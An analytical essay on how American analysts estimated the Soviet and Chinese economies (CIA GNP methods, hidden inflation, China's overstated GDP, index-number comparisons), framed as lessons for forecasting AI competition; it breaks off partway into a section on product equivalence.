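# What past misjudgments of rival economies teach forecasters of AI races

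## Three kinds of forecast about a rival economy

A government in a long contest with another state wants to know how strong the other side's economy is, since output pays for weapons, research and allies. When the rival publishes few figures, or figures that few people trust, analysts have to estimate its output. American analysts did this for the Soviet Union from the early 1950s until the country dissolved in 1991. American officials, scholars and journalists have done it less systematically for China since the 1970s. Analysts now do similar work on artificial intelligence (AI). They try to estimate how much compute (computing power for training and running AI models) China has, how fast its factories can add to it, and whether American export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, will hold the country back.

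Those questions call for three different claims. A size claim is about how large the rival economy is now, and a growth claim is about how fast it will expand. A break claim is that the fall of the regime, a shortage or an embargo will interrupt that growth. People confuse the three because a large economy looks stable and a slow-growing one looks about to collapse.

Most Cold War claims about the size of a rival economy used gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. It counts tanks and unwanted tractors as well as bread, so it can rise while the shops are empty. Douglas MacEachin made this point in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* against critics who thought that an economy with worsening food shortages could not be growing as fast as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported. He had run the agency's Office of Soviet Analysis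 in the late 1980s, so he was defending his own office's work, but he was right about GNP.

### The Soviet and Chinese records

The Soviet estimates came mainly from the CIA. In 1951 Max Millikan, the first director of its Office of Research and Reports, listed the purposes of economic intelligence, starting with estimating the resources a potential enemy could put into its military. About two-thirds of the office's economic and geographic analysts worked on the Soviet Union, according to James Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. They pieced together national accounts from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers, using methods that the economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues had developed. Their readers included presidents, the Pentagon, the Commerce Department officials who ran export controls, and Congress, whose Joint Economic Committee printed dozens of the papers. After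 the Soviet collapse, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan charged that the agency had judged the Soviet economy to be roughly three times its actual size. Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* rejects most of that charge. So did a committee of outside economists that reviewed the work for the House of Representatives in 1991, though it faulted the way the CIA compared the two economies. The committee's verdict deserves more weight than Noren's, because he, like MacEachin, had worked on the estimates.

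Forecasts about China came from many sources. An early one, a 1974 CIA report, looked ahead to 2000. King (2023), in *CIA Cold War China Forecasting*, judges it about half reliable because its writers foresaw a flexible Maoism and a mixed economy but picked the wrong successors to Mao. From the 1990s on, the forecasts came from professors, a Pentagon-sponsored panel and popular writers, and they reached investors and newspaper readers as well as officials. The best known is Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001). These later forecasters mostly made break claims, and few kept up a series of measurements that anyone could check year by year.

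AI forecasters look to these two records because they face problems similar to those of the earlier analysts. Part of the rival's economy is hidden, as China's current output of AI chips is. The rival's official figures are also suspect. Soviet claims for industrial growth around 1960 ran about two percentage points a year above the CIA's estimates. *The China Problem*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1995, reported a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the American military, that put Chinese military spending at twenty times the official number. The Pentagon ordered that study, so its estimate also needs to be treated with care. Finally, the audience has a stake in the answer. King argues that American commentators find it safe and patriotic to predict China's collapse, while a forecast of Chinese dominance serves anyone who wants money for AI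 projects and fewer rules on them.

### Right on one claim, wrong on another

The first kind of forecast concerns size and growth. In 1984 CIA analysts put Soviet GNP at 55 percent of American GNP, down from 58 percent in 1975. These figures were probably too high. Noren thinks realistic corrections would lower a ratio of 50 percent to no less than 40, and Charles Wolf, a RAND economist, put the true figure at 30 percent or less. But the analysts were right that the Soviet Union was losing ground.

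Analysts can misjudge the size of an economy and still get its growth rate right. If they overstate output by the same 25 percent every year, the error cancels when they divide one year's output by the previous year's. Errors in the growth rate, however, compound. If an economy grows at 2 percent a year and analysts record 4, their estimate of its size will be nearly 50 percent too high after twenty years, even if they started from the correct level.

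A forecast can also be right about growth and wrong about a political break. Another CIA paper from 1984 forecast Soviet growth of 2 percent a year or less, which was a fair description of the economy. It also gave a low chance that by 1990 the slowdown would lead to widespread unrest, significant liberalisation or a leadership with very different aims abroad. Mikhail Gorbachev took power eight months later. Noren concedes that these predictions were wrong in most respects.

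By contrast, Henry Rowen, an American policy scholar, paired a good growth claim with a bad break claim. In 1996 he noticed that every country above a certain income per head, except oil exporters, was rated at least "Partly Free" by Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights and civil liberties. In an article for the Hoover Institution he projected that China would reach about $7,000 a head by 2015 and be opening up politically by then. Eleven years later he repeated the forecast in *When will the Chinese people be free* and added that China would be Free by 2025. Chinese income per head passed his projection by 2015, but Freedom House rated the country Not Free in both 2015 and 2025.

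A break claim can be right about the cause and still fail. CIA analysts warned in 1977 that Soviet oil output would peak by the early 1980s at the latest and then drop sharply, because water was flooding the wells and new reserves were not keeping up. Those problems were real, but output was still setting records in 1987 because Moscow moved resources into Siberian fields faster than the analysts had expected.

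### What counts as an error

Nobody can score a forecast without a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. In 2011 the research arm of the American intelligence agencies opened a public forecasting tournament. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives a typical question from it, whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014, which anyone could mark once the date had passed. Gordon Chang promised on his website that the Communist Party would not be running China by the end of the decade. He was wrong, and people can say so because his forecast was clear. The political scientist David Shambaugh wrote in March 2015 that "the endgame of communist rule in China has begun" (quoted in Levine, 2015, *Is China Cracking Up*). That line can't be scored in the same way because it gives no date by which communist rule would end.

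Forecasters who miss a date often reply that the event is merely late. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, list this "off-on-timing" defence among the standard ones, and it is sometimes reasonable. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a book whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It did, but it collapsed seven years later. But a forecaster who may extend the deadline whenever it passes can never be shown to be wrong, so the extension has to count as a new forecast and the old one as a miss.

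Vague words about likelihood do similar damage. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They thought its odds were around thirty percent and wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the report meant that the odds were not too good, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found similar vagueness in the forecasts that one Canadian intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. About 16 percent used only "could" or "might" to express likelihood, and roughly a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities described events too loosely for anyone to decide whether they had happened.

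Forecasts about closed economies are harder to check than forecasts of missile launches, because the outcome is itself an estimate. In 1954, CIA analysts projected that Soviet GNP would grow by 4.2 to 5.2 percent a year until 1975, and the CIA later estimated the actual rate at 5.1 percent. The match is stronger evidence that the CIA's method was consistent than that it was right. Even *The CIA Vindicated*, a sympathetic account in The National Interest, concedes that trying to tell 2.0 percent growth from 2.5 was false precision.

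Some forecasts give a probability. If a forecaster gives a regime a 20 percent chance of falling within ten years and it falls, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because about one in five such forecasts should end that way. A single outcome is still some evidence. If a second forecaster had said 2 percent, the fall would be ten times as likely on the first forecaster's view as on the second's, and readers should shift their trust toward the first. But it takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20 percent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Chang gave no probability. He wrote "will", and one miss is enough to discredit a claim of near certainty.

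Reported odds can also turn out to be a count of the forecasters who think an outcome possible. In February 1995, the Christian Science Monitor's *China Without Deng* described the fuss over a Pentagon-sponsored panel on what would follow the death of China's leader, Deng Xiaoping. Word had spread that the specialists saw a 50-50 chance of a Soviet-style breakup, but the written report recorded that close to half of them thought some eventual disintegration could occur. That finding had no date attached, and readers can infer little from it about how probable any of the specialists thought disintegration was. Participants told the newspaper that most of the group had considered a Soviet-style breakup the least likely outcome.

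With enough scored forecasts, errors can be separated into scatter and bias. Scatter falls on both sides of the truth, and averaging more estimates reduces it. Bias falls consistently on one side, so averaging doesn't remove it, but it can be corrected once it is known, much as the owner of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy can subtract two kilos. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts' probabilities were consistently too close to 50 percent, so they applied one formula to every forecast. It turns a stated probability *f* into *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ), and with *a* at 2.2 a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92. The typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency shrank from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose *a* to fit these same forecasts, so the correction might have helped less on new ones.

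People who know their subject intimately can still make heavily biased forecasts. Doctors who lead clinical trials gave their own trials a 72 percent chance of closing on time on average, but 13 percent did, according to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. The Brier score, a common measure of such errors, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The doctors scored 0.52, while a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual trials and quoted how often trials close on time would have scored 0.14.

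That frequency is a base rate, meaning how often an event happens across a class of similar cases. The hard part is choosing the class. Rowen used a kind of base rate when he put China among countries above a certain income, and China turned out to be an exception. *The Longest March* (2018) contains a re-run of his model that yields no Chinese democracy before 2030 to 2035 at the earliest, so his error may lie partly in the date he drew from the pattern and not in the pattern itself. Amy Zegart, a scholar of intelligence, goes further in an essay excerpted by the John Locke Foundation. She thinks forecasters have misjudged China because they look for patterns in a country that has always been one of a kind. She may be right, but every clinical trial is one of a kind too, and the doctors knew exactly how theirs differed from the rest, so uniqueness alone is not a good reason to ignore a base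 rate.

### A sample of famous failures

The lessons of this history rest on two main cases, both famous because something went wrong or seemed to. Few people write histories of estimates that turned out fine, so these cases can't show how often forecasts fail. Mandel and Barnes included the successes as well. They scored every forecast from the unit that they could, 1,514 in all, and found 94 percent on the right side of even odds.

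That figure is little reason to trust forecasts of a rival's economy decades ahead. Tetlock and Mellers objected that 96 percent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that many were easy. The American tournament was also short-range. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock 2015) reports on its more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events, all within two years. Tetlock's earlier work included longer forecasts by political experts, often five years or more, and the experts did badly on those.

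Looking only at failures also makes it hard to tell which habits caused them. Analysts who extended a trend and were wrong are easy to find in the Soviet record, but if most analysts who extend trends turn out right, the habit is a good one even though it sometimes fails.

The two cases are also connected. Before he wrote about China, Rowen had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies' joint estimates, and the Pentagon panel debated China's future by asking whether it would follow the same course as the Soviet Union. Tetlock and Mellers write that agencies blamed for missing an event resolve not to repeat the mistake, and so raise alarms more readily without getting better at telling true alarms from false ones. Many people's recent failure to foresee the Soviet collapse may have influenced some of the forecasts of Chinese collapse.

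## Measuring output when official figures cannot be trusted

Any forecast of a rival's growth starts from a record of how fast its economy has grown. The Soviet government published such a record, and Western economists agreed that its growth rates were too high but disagreed about what should replace them. The CIA relied on the building-block method, which estimates the output of each sector separately, often from physical quantities such as tons of steel, and adds the results to get the country's total output.

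### From tons of steel to national output

CIA analysts first tried to measure Soviet growth the way Western statistical offices usually measure their own countries' growth, by adding up what the country spends and removing the effect of rising prices. They had to estimate price indexes for the different kinds of spending, and Noren calls the attempt mostly abortive. They settled instead on measuring the growth of each sector directly and adding the sectors up.

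The sum started from a detailed picture of the economy in one base year. *Status of GAO's Review of Estimates of the Soviet Economy* (Mendelowitz, 1990), which the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of government agencies for Congress, presented to the Senate, describes the steps. Analysts drew up accounts of what households and the state earned and spent in the base year, which was 1982 in the last version. These accounts gave them total GNP in "established" prices, which Soviet planners set.

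They then divided the total among sectors such as industry, agriculture and transport. They had to know how much each industry bought from the others, because adding the full value of a tractor to the full value of its steel counts the steel twice. Input-output tables record those purchases, and the Soviet government published parts of them. Vladimir Treml of Duke University and his colleagues partly reconstructed the tables for 1959, 1966, 1972, 1976 and 1982.

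Established prices were a poor guide to how much each sector mattered. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that the planners set wages by decree, put no price on land or capital, and taxed some goods heavily while subsidising others. If the state sells meat for less than it costs to produce, established prices give farming too little weight. The CIA inherited Bergson's remedy, which was to value each product at factor cost, meaning the cost of the labour and capital used to make it. Analysts took out the sales taxes, added back the subsidies, and replaced the planners' arbitrary profit margins with a uniform return on capital.

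For every other year they estimated how much each sector had grown since the base year. Mostly they used counts of things produced, and where they had no counts they used ruble values. Growth of the whole economy is then a weighted average:

growth of GNP = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Here *g* is a sector's growth rate and *s* is its share of base-year output at factor cost. The CIA estimated that between 1973 and 1982 Soviet industry and construction grew by 2.5 percent a year and trade, transport and services by 2.9 percent, while farm output shrank by 1.1 percent. If their shares were 45, 35 and 20 percent (round numbers, for illustration), the economy grew by about 1.9 percent a year. With shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, growth falls to about 1.5 percent. An error in the weights matters most when one sector is doing much worse than the others, as Soviet farming was.

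This took a great deal of labour. By spring 2001 the agency had declassified 215 publications on Soviet civil industry, 152 on agriculture, 219 on transport and communications and 155 on energy. One of them, from 1953, was a 315-page study of coal-mining equipment. In 1982 the CIA published its concepts, methods and data in full for the first time, with separate studies of GNP, industry, agriculture and consumption. Outside economists could then see how the analysts had reached a figure and dispute particular steps.

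Most of the method's counts came from Soviet factories, a weakness that no amount of labour could remove. Inflation doesn't distort a count of tons of coal, but managers can misreport it, and it doesn't measure quality. Farming was the easiest sector to check from outside. In 1957 analysts assessed Khrushchev's programme to plough up new land in the east by comparing its soils with those of the Canadian wheat belt and studying sixteen years of yields from similar Soviet regions. They concluded that average yields would be little more than half what official statements implied. By the 1970s analysts were combining weather data and satellite images to follow the grain crop as it grew.

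The agency also faced criticism for underestimating Soviet growth. Michael Boretsky, an American critic, argued in 1987 that its analysts had missed much of the growth in new and improved products, overstating Soviet inflation and so understating the growth of output. *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison 2000), an earlier paper by the same historian, describes his argument.

### Why the official figures ran high

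The first Western economists to study Soviet statistics closely doubted that the figures were simply invented. They looked for a way honest-seeming bookkeeping could inflate reported growth, and found one in the prices planners used.

Under the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, Soviet planners gave factories output targets and rewarded managers who met them. They could set targets for coal in tons and for electricity in kilowatt-hours. Machines and consumer goods came in too many varieties for that, so planners set those targets in rubles. Prices were rising fast, and a factory could have met a ruble target by charging more. To prevent this, the planners valued all output at the fixed prices of 1926/27.

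The trouble came from products that nobody had made in 1926/27, which by the mid-1930s were the majority in many branches. Harrison describes how a new product entered the books at roughly its cost when production began. That cost was high because the first units are expensive to make and because prices in general had risen since 1926/27. The product then kept its launch price in the statistics even after mass production had made it cheap.

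Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a year, valued at their 1926/27 price of 100 rubles each. It then adds 100 machines a year of a new model. At launch, the new model costs twice as much to make as the old one, and general prices have tripled since 1926/27, so the official statistics value it at 600 rubles. A few years later, it costs no more to make than the old model but is still valued at 600 rubles. Measured by production cost, the factory's output has doubled, but in the official statistics it has risen sevenfold, from 10,000 rubles to 70,000. The assumed tripling of prices is consistent with Bergson's accounts, which imply that Soviet prices rose between three and five times from 1928 to 1937.

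When price rises end up in the figures for output, economists call it hidden inflation. Part of the excess in those figures was real, since a new machine may do things that the old one couldn't, and nobody can observe what a 1935 machine would have sold for in 1926. But planners knew that something was wrong, and they told factories to divide each new price by a measure of general inflation before reporting it. Factories chose measures as close to one as they could. Planners usually found out after the government had announced the results, when a ban from higher up prevented them from lowering the figures.

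Official Soviet figures show industrial output rising more than elevenfold between 1928 and 1950 and national income more than eightfold. Most Western estimates show industrial output rising three- to sevenfold and national income two- to threefold. One Western economist, Richard Moorsteen, came close to reproducing the official figures for machinery, which is surprising because new products were most common in that branch. Harrison concludes that hidden inflation was large in industry as a whole but not in every branch, and that the lowest estimate isn't necessarily the best. New products also distort Western statistics. Western statisticians tend to be slow to include them and to mistake better quality for higher prices, so they understate growth.

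Soviet statisticians stopped using 1926/27 prices around 1950, but managers still had an incentive to inflate output because their bonuses depended on the same production statistics that Moscow later published as economic growth. Harrison cites Goodhart's law, which holds that once people use an indicator to control behaviour, the behaviour changes and the indicator stops being accurate.

### Three records of Soviet growth

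Grigorii Khanin, one of the first Soviet critics of the official statistics to get a public hearing, computed his own series. Harrison compares it with the official series and the CIA's final version of 1990.

| Average growth per year, percent | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
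| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

For the whole period, the CIA and Khanin both estimate growth of 3.8 percent a year, or roughly a fourfold increase. The official figure was a 10.8-fold increase, which requires growth of about 6.6 percent a year. (Harrison gives the official average as 5.2 percent in his text and 5.8 in his table, but neither rate would produce that increase.) An American intelligence agency and a dissenting Soviet economist had little reason to copy each other, so their agreement on the total is good evidence that it was about right.

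They agreed much less about timing. In Khanin's estimates, the Soviet economy boomed in the 1950s and had nearly stopped growing by the early 1980s. In the CIA's, growth slowed later and more gently. Between 1975 and 1985 Soviet output grew by about 46 percent on the official figures, 20 percent on the CIA's and 8 percent on Khanin's. Because the population was also growing, Khanin's figures imply that output per head was almost flat in the early 1980s. Part of the difference may come from coverage. Khanin, like the Soviet statisticians, measured net material product, which leaves out most services, and in the CIA's accounts services were growing faster than industry or farming in those years. Harrison thinks such differences of definition are mostly unimportant.

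The gap between the official Soviet growth rate and the CIA's estimate shrank from five percentage points a year in the 1950s to between about two and three for the next twenty-five years, and to 0.3 after 1985. An analyst who had learned in the 1950s to take five points off every Soviet claim would have concluded that the economy was shrinking in the late 1970s, when even Khanin thought it was still growing by 1 percent a year. Subtracting a fixed amount from official figures is therefore unreliable, because their bias can change with the pressure on the people who report them.

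### The slowdown of 1964

The CIA's estimates first changed Washington's view of the Soviet economy in January 1964, when the agency reported that growth had dropped from between 6 and 10 percent a year in the 1950s to less than 2.5 percent in 1962 and 1963. President Lyndon Johnson sent a delegation to brief the European allies, and the CIA held a press conference. A front-page New York Times headline that month, "U.S. Will Cite Lag in Soviet Growth to Deter Credits", showed that the government had a use for the finding beyond informing the public. Reporters seemed more interested in the agency's motives for going public than in the finding.

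The finding was right that Soviet growth was slowing, but it exaggerated the slowdown. Its starting point was too high, since the CIA's later series put growth in the 1950s at 5.2 percent. The low figure for 1962–63 was due in large part to bad harvests. Growth then recovered somewhat, averaging 4.8 percent for 1960–65 in the 1990 series.

Soviet harvests swung so widely that analysts could learn very little from one or two years of data. Farm output fell 8.9 percent in 1972 and rose 18.9 percent in 1973, and economy-wide output per head went from a slight fall to a rise of more than 7 percent.

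Industrial figures were better evidence that the slowdown would last, since harvests affect industry much less. The CIA found that industrial growth had fallen from 8.6 percent a year in 1956–59 to 6.7 percent in 1960–63. A study in November 1964 also found that growth in Soviet industry's total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by more labour and capital, had fallen from nearly 5 percent a year in 1954–60 to about 2 percent in 1961–63. The analysts wrote that part of this slowdown was likely to persist, and it did.

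Few people had expected such a sudden change. One American specialist wrote in 1966 that he and most of his colleagues had foreseen some slowing, but that the economy had faltered "like a horse going lame".

### Did the CIA miss the decline?

Senator Moynihan wrote in 1990 that Americans had hugely overestimated the size and growth of the Soviet economy for forty years, and had gone into debt to arm themselves against a country whose home front was collapsing. He said he had seen by 1979 that Soviet growth was coming to a halt, while the intelligence agencies "kept reporting that the economy was soaring". He wanted to abolish the CIA. The columnist William Safire wrote that the agency's misreading of the Soviet economy was to intelligence evaluation what the Bay of Pigs had been to operations. By the mid-1990s, much of the press treated the failure as established fact.

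The CIA's own publications contradict Moynihan. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* quotes Rush Greenslade, the agency's leading expert on the Soviet economy, who in 1966 called the Soviet slowdown "a well-known story". In the summer of 1977 The New York Times reported a CIA prediction of further slowing. In June 1979, the year in which Moynihan says he understood what was happening, the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, told Congress that the growth rate would inevitably keep falling through most of the 1980s. Turner had already explained in 1977 that the Soviet Union could not go on making up for inefficiency by adding labour and capital, as it had for twenty-five years.

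MacEachin was defending his former office when he collected Turner's statements, along with papers that the CIA declassified later. But Turner testified in public, so readers can check what Congress heard without relying on MacEachin. The outside economists who reviewed the work for the House of Representatives in 1991 found most of the reports from 1979 to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". They also found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the annual public reports could have thought the Soviet economy was booming.

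Moynihan was right about the late 1950s. CIA director Allen Dulles told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry might grow by 8 or 9 percent a year for another decade and dangerously narrow the gap with America. But Moynihan spoke of forty years, and the agency abandoned Dulles's view within about five.

Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist, made a more careful criticism. He argued that if Soviet GNP had really grown by nearly 2 percent a year in the early 1980s, there would have been little need for reform, and Gorbachev's urgency would make no sense. MacEachin gave him the same answer he gave the critics who pointed to food shortages, and added that the agency had itself called the consumer economy "primitive" and "grossly unbalanced". That answer does not show that growth was 1.8 percent rather than the 0.6 percent Khanin found, and on that narrower point Åslund may have been closer to the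 truth.

By the late Soviet years, the debate had become biased towards low estimates. Harrison describes a contest for credibility that pushed figures only downwards, because people trusted a low figure for being low. Critics attacked the more elaborate estimates as too scholarly and too remote from experience, and Abraham Becker, a RAND economist who reviewed the debate in 1994, collected examples. According to Harrison, Becker also recorded that critics faulted the CIA's totals both for including too much and for not measuring every aspect of people's welfare.

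Angus Maddison, an authority on the long-run history of national incomes, defended the CIA's estimates of Soviet output in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998). He found that the CIA's work had considerable merit, especially in estimating growth rates, and regretted that harsh criticism had helped to end it in 1991. His support carries some weight, but he did not measure Soviet output separately. His own figures are CIA estimates that he rescaled to fit an international comparison of incomes.

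A similar circularity affects any test of the CIA's projections, including its 1954 projection, which its own later figures appeared to confirm. The agency also kept revising its estimates of past growth. Between 1982 and 1990 it cut its estimate of growth per head in 1961–80 from 3.0 to 2.5 percent a year. Growth from 1953 to 1975 was about 4.5 percent a year on the 1990 figures, compared with 5.1 percent on the 1982 figures.

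Khanin's series partly avoids this circularity because the CIA didn't produce it. His figures imply growth of about 5 percent a year from 1953 to 1975, which is also within the range of 4.2 to 5.2 percent that the analysts projected in 1954. The official rates imply nearly 8 percent, well above that range. These rough calculations assume that growth in 1953–60 matched the average for the decade.

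The CIA made outside checking harder than necessary. It had published a large body of work on its methods before the GAO began its review, but Mendelowitz told the Senate in July 1990 that the agency would not hand over internal critiques, name the experts it had consulted or even meet his staff. GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) recommended that the CIA collect new Soviet price data, present its comparison of the two economies as a range and explain how it set the limits. The GAO later closed the recommendations without action because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

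### China's official growth

China's figures now raise the same question. Local governments collect much of the data behind China's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced inside the country, which for most purposes is the same as GNP. The Communist Party has long judged local officials partly by the growth they report, so they, like Soviet factory managers, gain from reporting high numbers. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead, according to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later released.

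China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that local figures are exaggerated and lowers them before publishing a national total. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, Chen, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) tested whether these corrections were large enough. They re-estimated the output of industrial firms, wholesalers and retailers from value-added tax records, because inventing sales is less attractive when they are taxed. They found the bureau's corrections roughly accurate until 2008. After that, local exaggeration grew but the corrections did not, and they estimate that official figures overstated growth by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2016. That would have left the economy about a tenth smaller in 2016 than the official growth rates implied. Tax records can also mislead, because stricter collection would look like faster growth.

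Satellite records of night lights offer another check on growth figures, because richer places give off more light at night and the records don't depend on officials. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the growth of night lights with reported GDP growth across many countries. He found that the same increase in light goes with a larger reported increase in GDP in authoritarian countries than in democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so a reported 8 percent might mean true growth of about 6 percent. This estimate is for autocracies in general, not China in particular, but the China estimate from Chen and colleagues gives a similar result. Official Chinese growth averaged a little under 8 percent a year in 2011–16, and subtracting the 1.8 points they found also leaves about 6 percent.

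Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of satellite data in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated*. They used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators, including the ones Li had mentioned, and estimated growth from the weighted combination. The results did not support a popular suspicion that the economy had contracted sharply in late 2015, and were consistent with growth above the official rate.

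The two satellite studies can disagree because they use light differently. Martínez treats an unusually high ratio of reported growth to light as a sign of exaggeration. Clark and his co-authors use light only to choose among indicators, then estimate growth from those indicators. If bank lending has a large weight, a credit boom will raise their estimate whether or not the loans paid for anything useful. Martínez's approach also has a weakness, because the same amount of growth may produce more extra light in some countries than in others for reasons unrelated to honesty. The tax evidence seems the strongest of the three for the years after 2008, because it comes closest to the transactions that GDP is supposed to count.

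At the end of 2024 the Rhodium Group, an American research firm, put China's growth that year at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, shortly before the government announced 5 percent. Its analysts estimated growth from spending. With property construction shrinking and households cautious, they could not find enough growth in the rest of the economy to reach the official rate. The gap of more than two points is wider than the one Chen and colleagues measured. This may mean that exaggeration has grown or that Rhodium's figure is too low, and as Khanin's critics would have recognised, it is hard to tell which.

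A forecaster should rebuild a rival's growth rate from records that nobody is rewarded for inflating, average it over about five years, and report a range. Taking a fixed discount off the official rate would be a mistake, because the exaggeration in Soviet and Chinese figures changed over time. For the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, the range would have been 0.6 to 1.8 percent a year. For China in the first half of the 2010s, it would have been from about 6 percent to somewhat more than the government claimed.

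## Comparing the size of two economies

A growth rate compares an economy with its own past, but measuring a rival's relative size means comparing two countries that make different goods and charge different prices for them. Even with perfect data on both, the answer depends on whose prices the analyst uses to add up their goods. Economists call this the index-number problem.

### Two goods and two answers

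Suppose America makes 100 machines and 200 cars a year, and its rival makes 80 machines and 20 cars. In America a machine costs 2 dollars and a car costs 1. In the rival country, which makes few cars, a machine costs 1 ruble and a car costs 4.

| | Machines | Cars | Total at American prices | Total at the rival's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America | 100 | 200 | 400 | 900 |
| Rival | 80 | 20 | 180 | 160 |
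| Rival as percent of America | 80 | 10 | 45 | 18 |

The rival's economy is 45 percent as large as America's at American prices and 18 percent as large at its own prices, and both figures are correct but measure different things.

If prices reflect costs, they show how much of one good a country must give up to make more of another. American factories give up two cars for each extra machine. If they switched to the rival's mix of four machines for every car, they could make about 178 machines and 44 cars. The rival's 80 machines and 20 cars are 45 percent of that. Comparing output at American prices therefore shows how much the rival makes relative to what America could make with the same mix.

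The rival's factories give up four machines for each extra car. If they switched to the American mix of two cars for every machine, they could make only about 18 machines and 36 cars, which is 18 percent of American output. The comparison at the rival's prices therefore shows the relative size of the two economies if both made the American mix. If the rival had made exactly half as much of everything as America, its output would have been 50 percent of America's at any set of prices.

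These calculations assume that factories can switch from making cars to making machines at a constant rate. Real factories usually can't, because people and tools suited to cars are less good at making machines, so each extra machine means giving up more cars than the last. The two true ratios are then even further apart than 18 and 45 percent. Large-scale production tends to narrow the gap, since a country that makes more of something often learns to make it more efficiently.

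People who want a single number usually take the geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios multiplied together, which here is 28 percent. Unlike an ordinary average, it gives the same result whichever country comes first. But on the same assumptions, 28 percent is the right ratio only if both countries make about seven machines for every five cars, and neither does.

In *Comparisons of United States and USSR National Output* (1960), Abraham Becker of RAND argued that there was no one correct figure for Soviet GNP as a share of American GNP, whether a third, a half or two-thirds. Better data would not help, he wrote, because the two economies had different structures. He also rejected the argument that averaging the ratios in dollars and rubles cancels their biases. Nobody knew enough about how costs changed in either economy to say which way those biases ran, he answered, and "there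 is no economic meaning which can be attached to the average ratio."

### The comparison for 1955

The economist Morris Bornstein directed the CIA's first full comparison of the Soviet and American economies, which covered 1955. Analysts estimated Soviet spending in rubles on each part of GNP, then converted it into dollars based on what a ruble's worth of the same goods would cost in America. They converted American spending into rubles in the same way. Noren reproduces the results.

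| Soviet output as percent of American, 1955 | At ruble prices | At dollar prices | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 20.8 | 39.0 | 28.5 |
| Investment | 48.8 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Defence | 75.3 | 94.3 | 84.3 |
| Administration | 152.5 | 152.1 | 152.3 |
| GNP | 26.8 | 53.4 | 37.8 |

If both countries had produced the Soviet mix of goods, with its heavy share of weapons and machinery, Soviet output would have been about half of American output. If both had produced the American mix, with its cars, refrigerators and meat, it would have been about a quarter. A general judging whether America could match a Soviet-style military effort needed the first figure, which values output in dollars, while someone estimating how soon Soviet citizens might live like Americans needed the second, which values it in rubles. The 37.8 percent figure was not the right one for either question.

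The ratio of one economy's administration to the other's is almost the same in both currencies. This suggests that analysts treated administration as little more than a count of officials, because the price cancels out of the ratio when a category contains only one kind of thing.

The choice of prices also changes how much of its output a country appears to devote to defence. Becker noted that at ruble prices, defence took only 4 percent of American GNP in 1955, well under half its share at dollar prices. He drily suggested that advocates of a larger defence budget might use the figure. The share was lower in rubles because weapons were cheap relative to consumer goods in the Soviet Union, so ruble prices gave more weight to the consumer goods that made up much of American output.

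Most of the CIA's comparison papers contained all three sets of numbers, but people mostly quoted the mean. Allen Dulles told Congress in November 1959 that Soviet GNP had been 45 percent of American GNP the year before. Becker criticised this habit and cited Dulles's testimony as an example, but he exempted Bornstein, who had set the problem out properly.

Thirty years later, the House's panel of outside economists still found the averages meaningless and called the dollar estimates of Soviet GNP misleading. Noren replied that anyone who insisted on theoretical purity would have to throw out all international comparisons of income, including those of the United Nations. His argument is reasonable when a statistician must rank a hundred countries in one table, but it is weaker when there are only two countries and what they choose to produce is part of the dispute.

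### How much is a Soviet refrigerator worth?

Before analysts can use either set of prices, they have to decide which goods are equivalent. If they match a Soviet truck to an American truck that lasts twice as long, they count each Soviet truck as a full American one, and Soviet output looks too large in both currencies.

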